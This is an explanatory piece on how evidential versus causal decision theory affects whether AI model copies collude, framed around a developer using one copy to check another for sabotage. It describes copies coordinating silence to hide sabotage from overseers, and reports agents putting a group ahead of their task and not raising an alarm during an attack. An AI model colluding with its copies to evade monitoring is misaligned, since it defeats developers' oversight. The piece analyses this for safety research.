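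Cooperation between copies can harm other people. In the traditional story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police want both prisoners to confess. A developer who asks two copies of a model to check each other's work for sabotage is in the same position. If both copies have something to hide, each may prefer that neither reports the other. An EDT agent can treat its own silence as evidence that its copy will stay silent too, and they exchange no messages that the developer could catch. A CDT agent would report its copy if it gained anything by doing so. For this sort of reason, the Kimi researchers think that following CDT might make some strategies for taking power harder for models plotting against their developers.

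AI agents sometimes seem to act for a group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented cases in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. A commenter on the Kimi note points out that no agent raised the alarm when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Neither example shows that the agents used evidential reasoning. An agent that follows CDT can still sacrifice itself for a group it cares about, and agents that communicate or expect to meet again have causal reasons to cooperate. Training models to follow CDT would therefore remove only one reason for them to collude.

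Developers can also encourage cooperation without changing a model's decision theory, by grading the team's total instead of each player's own points. In the example of the 16 attempts, cooperators would then average about 1.47 and defectors about 0.53. A CDT agent that cared about the total would also cooperate, because with those payoffs its cooperation adds a point to the total whatever its copy does. The Kimi researchers think companies probably already reward teams this way. This risks teaching copies to value each other's success even when it conflicts with what their users want.

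The main argument for deliberately shaping these attitudes is that training may shape them anyway. Kimi's opinions about decision theory changed even though nobody had graded it on them. Developers may not notice such side effects unless they measure them. The Kimi researchers propose that one team try to produce the effect in realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

One possible defence is to tell the model to follow whichever policy it would selfishly want all its copies to follow. In the basic game it would then always cooperate, leaving no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector earned 4, the best policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that couldn't randomize reliably might then drift towards defection, although a tool for generating random numbers might help. Developers could instead tell the model to use CDT during these exercises, in the hope that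 it would associate CDT with the instruction and stop using it afterwards. But this could produce more defections for the training to reinforce.

The first reason to leave these attitudes alone is that no one knows much about the effects of changing them. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory, a model that cooperates well may also collude well, and commercial training may turn out to have only small side effects. Some intervention may also be unnecessary. One commenter on the Kimi note expects companies to make their agents coordinate for commercial reasons. Another replies that those reasons give companies no incentive to teach their models to think sensibly about decision theory in general.

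A developer might also hope to let the AI revise its own decision theory. Oesterheld notes that both EDT and CDT recommend changing to a slightly different theory, so people who have settled on one for themselves may still want to build a different one into a machine, and that they could let the machine make the change. The initial theory would still matter, because a program that starts with CDT will keep defecting against copies of itself that already exist.
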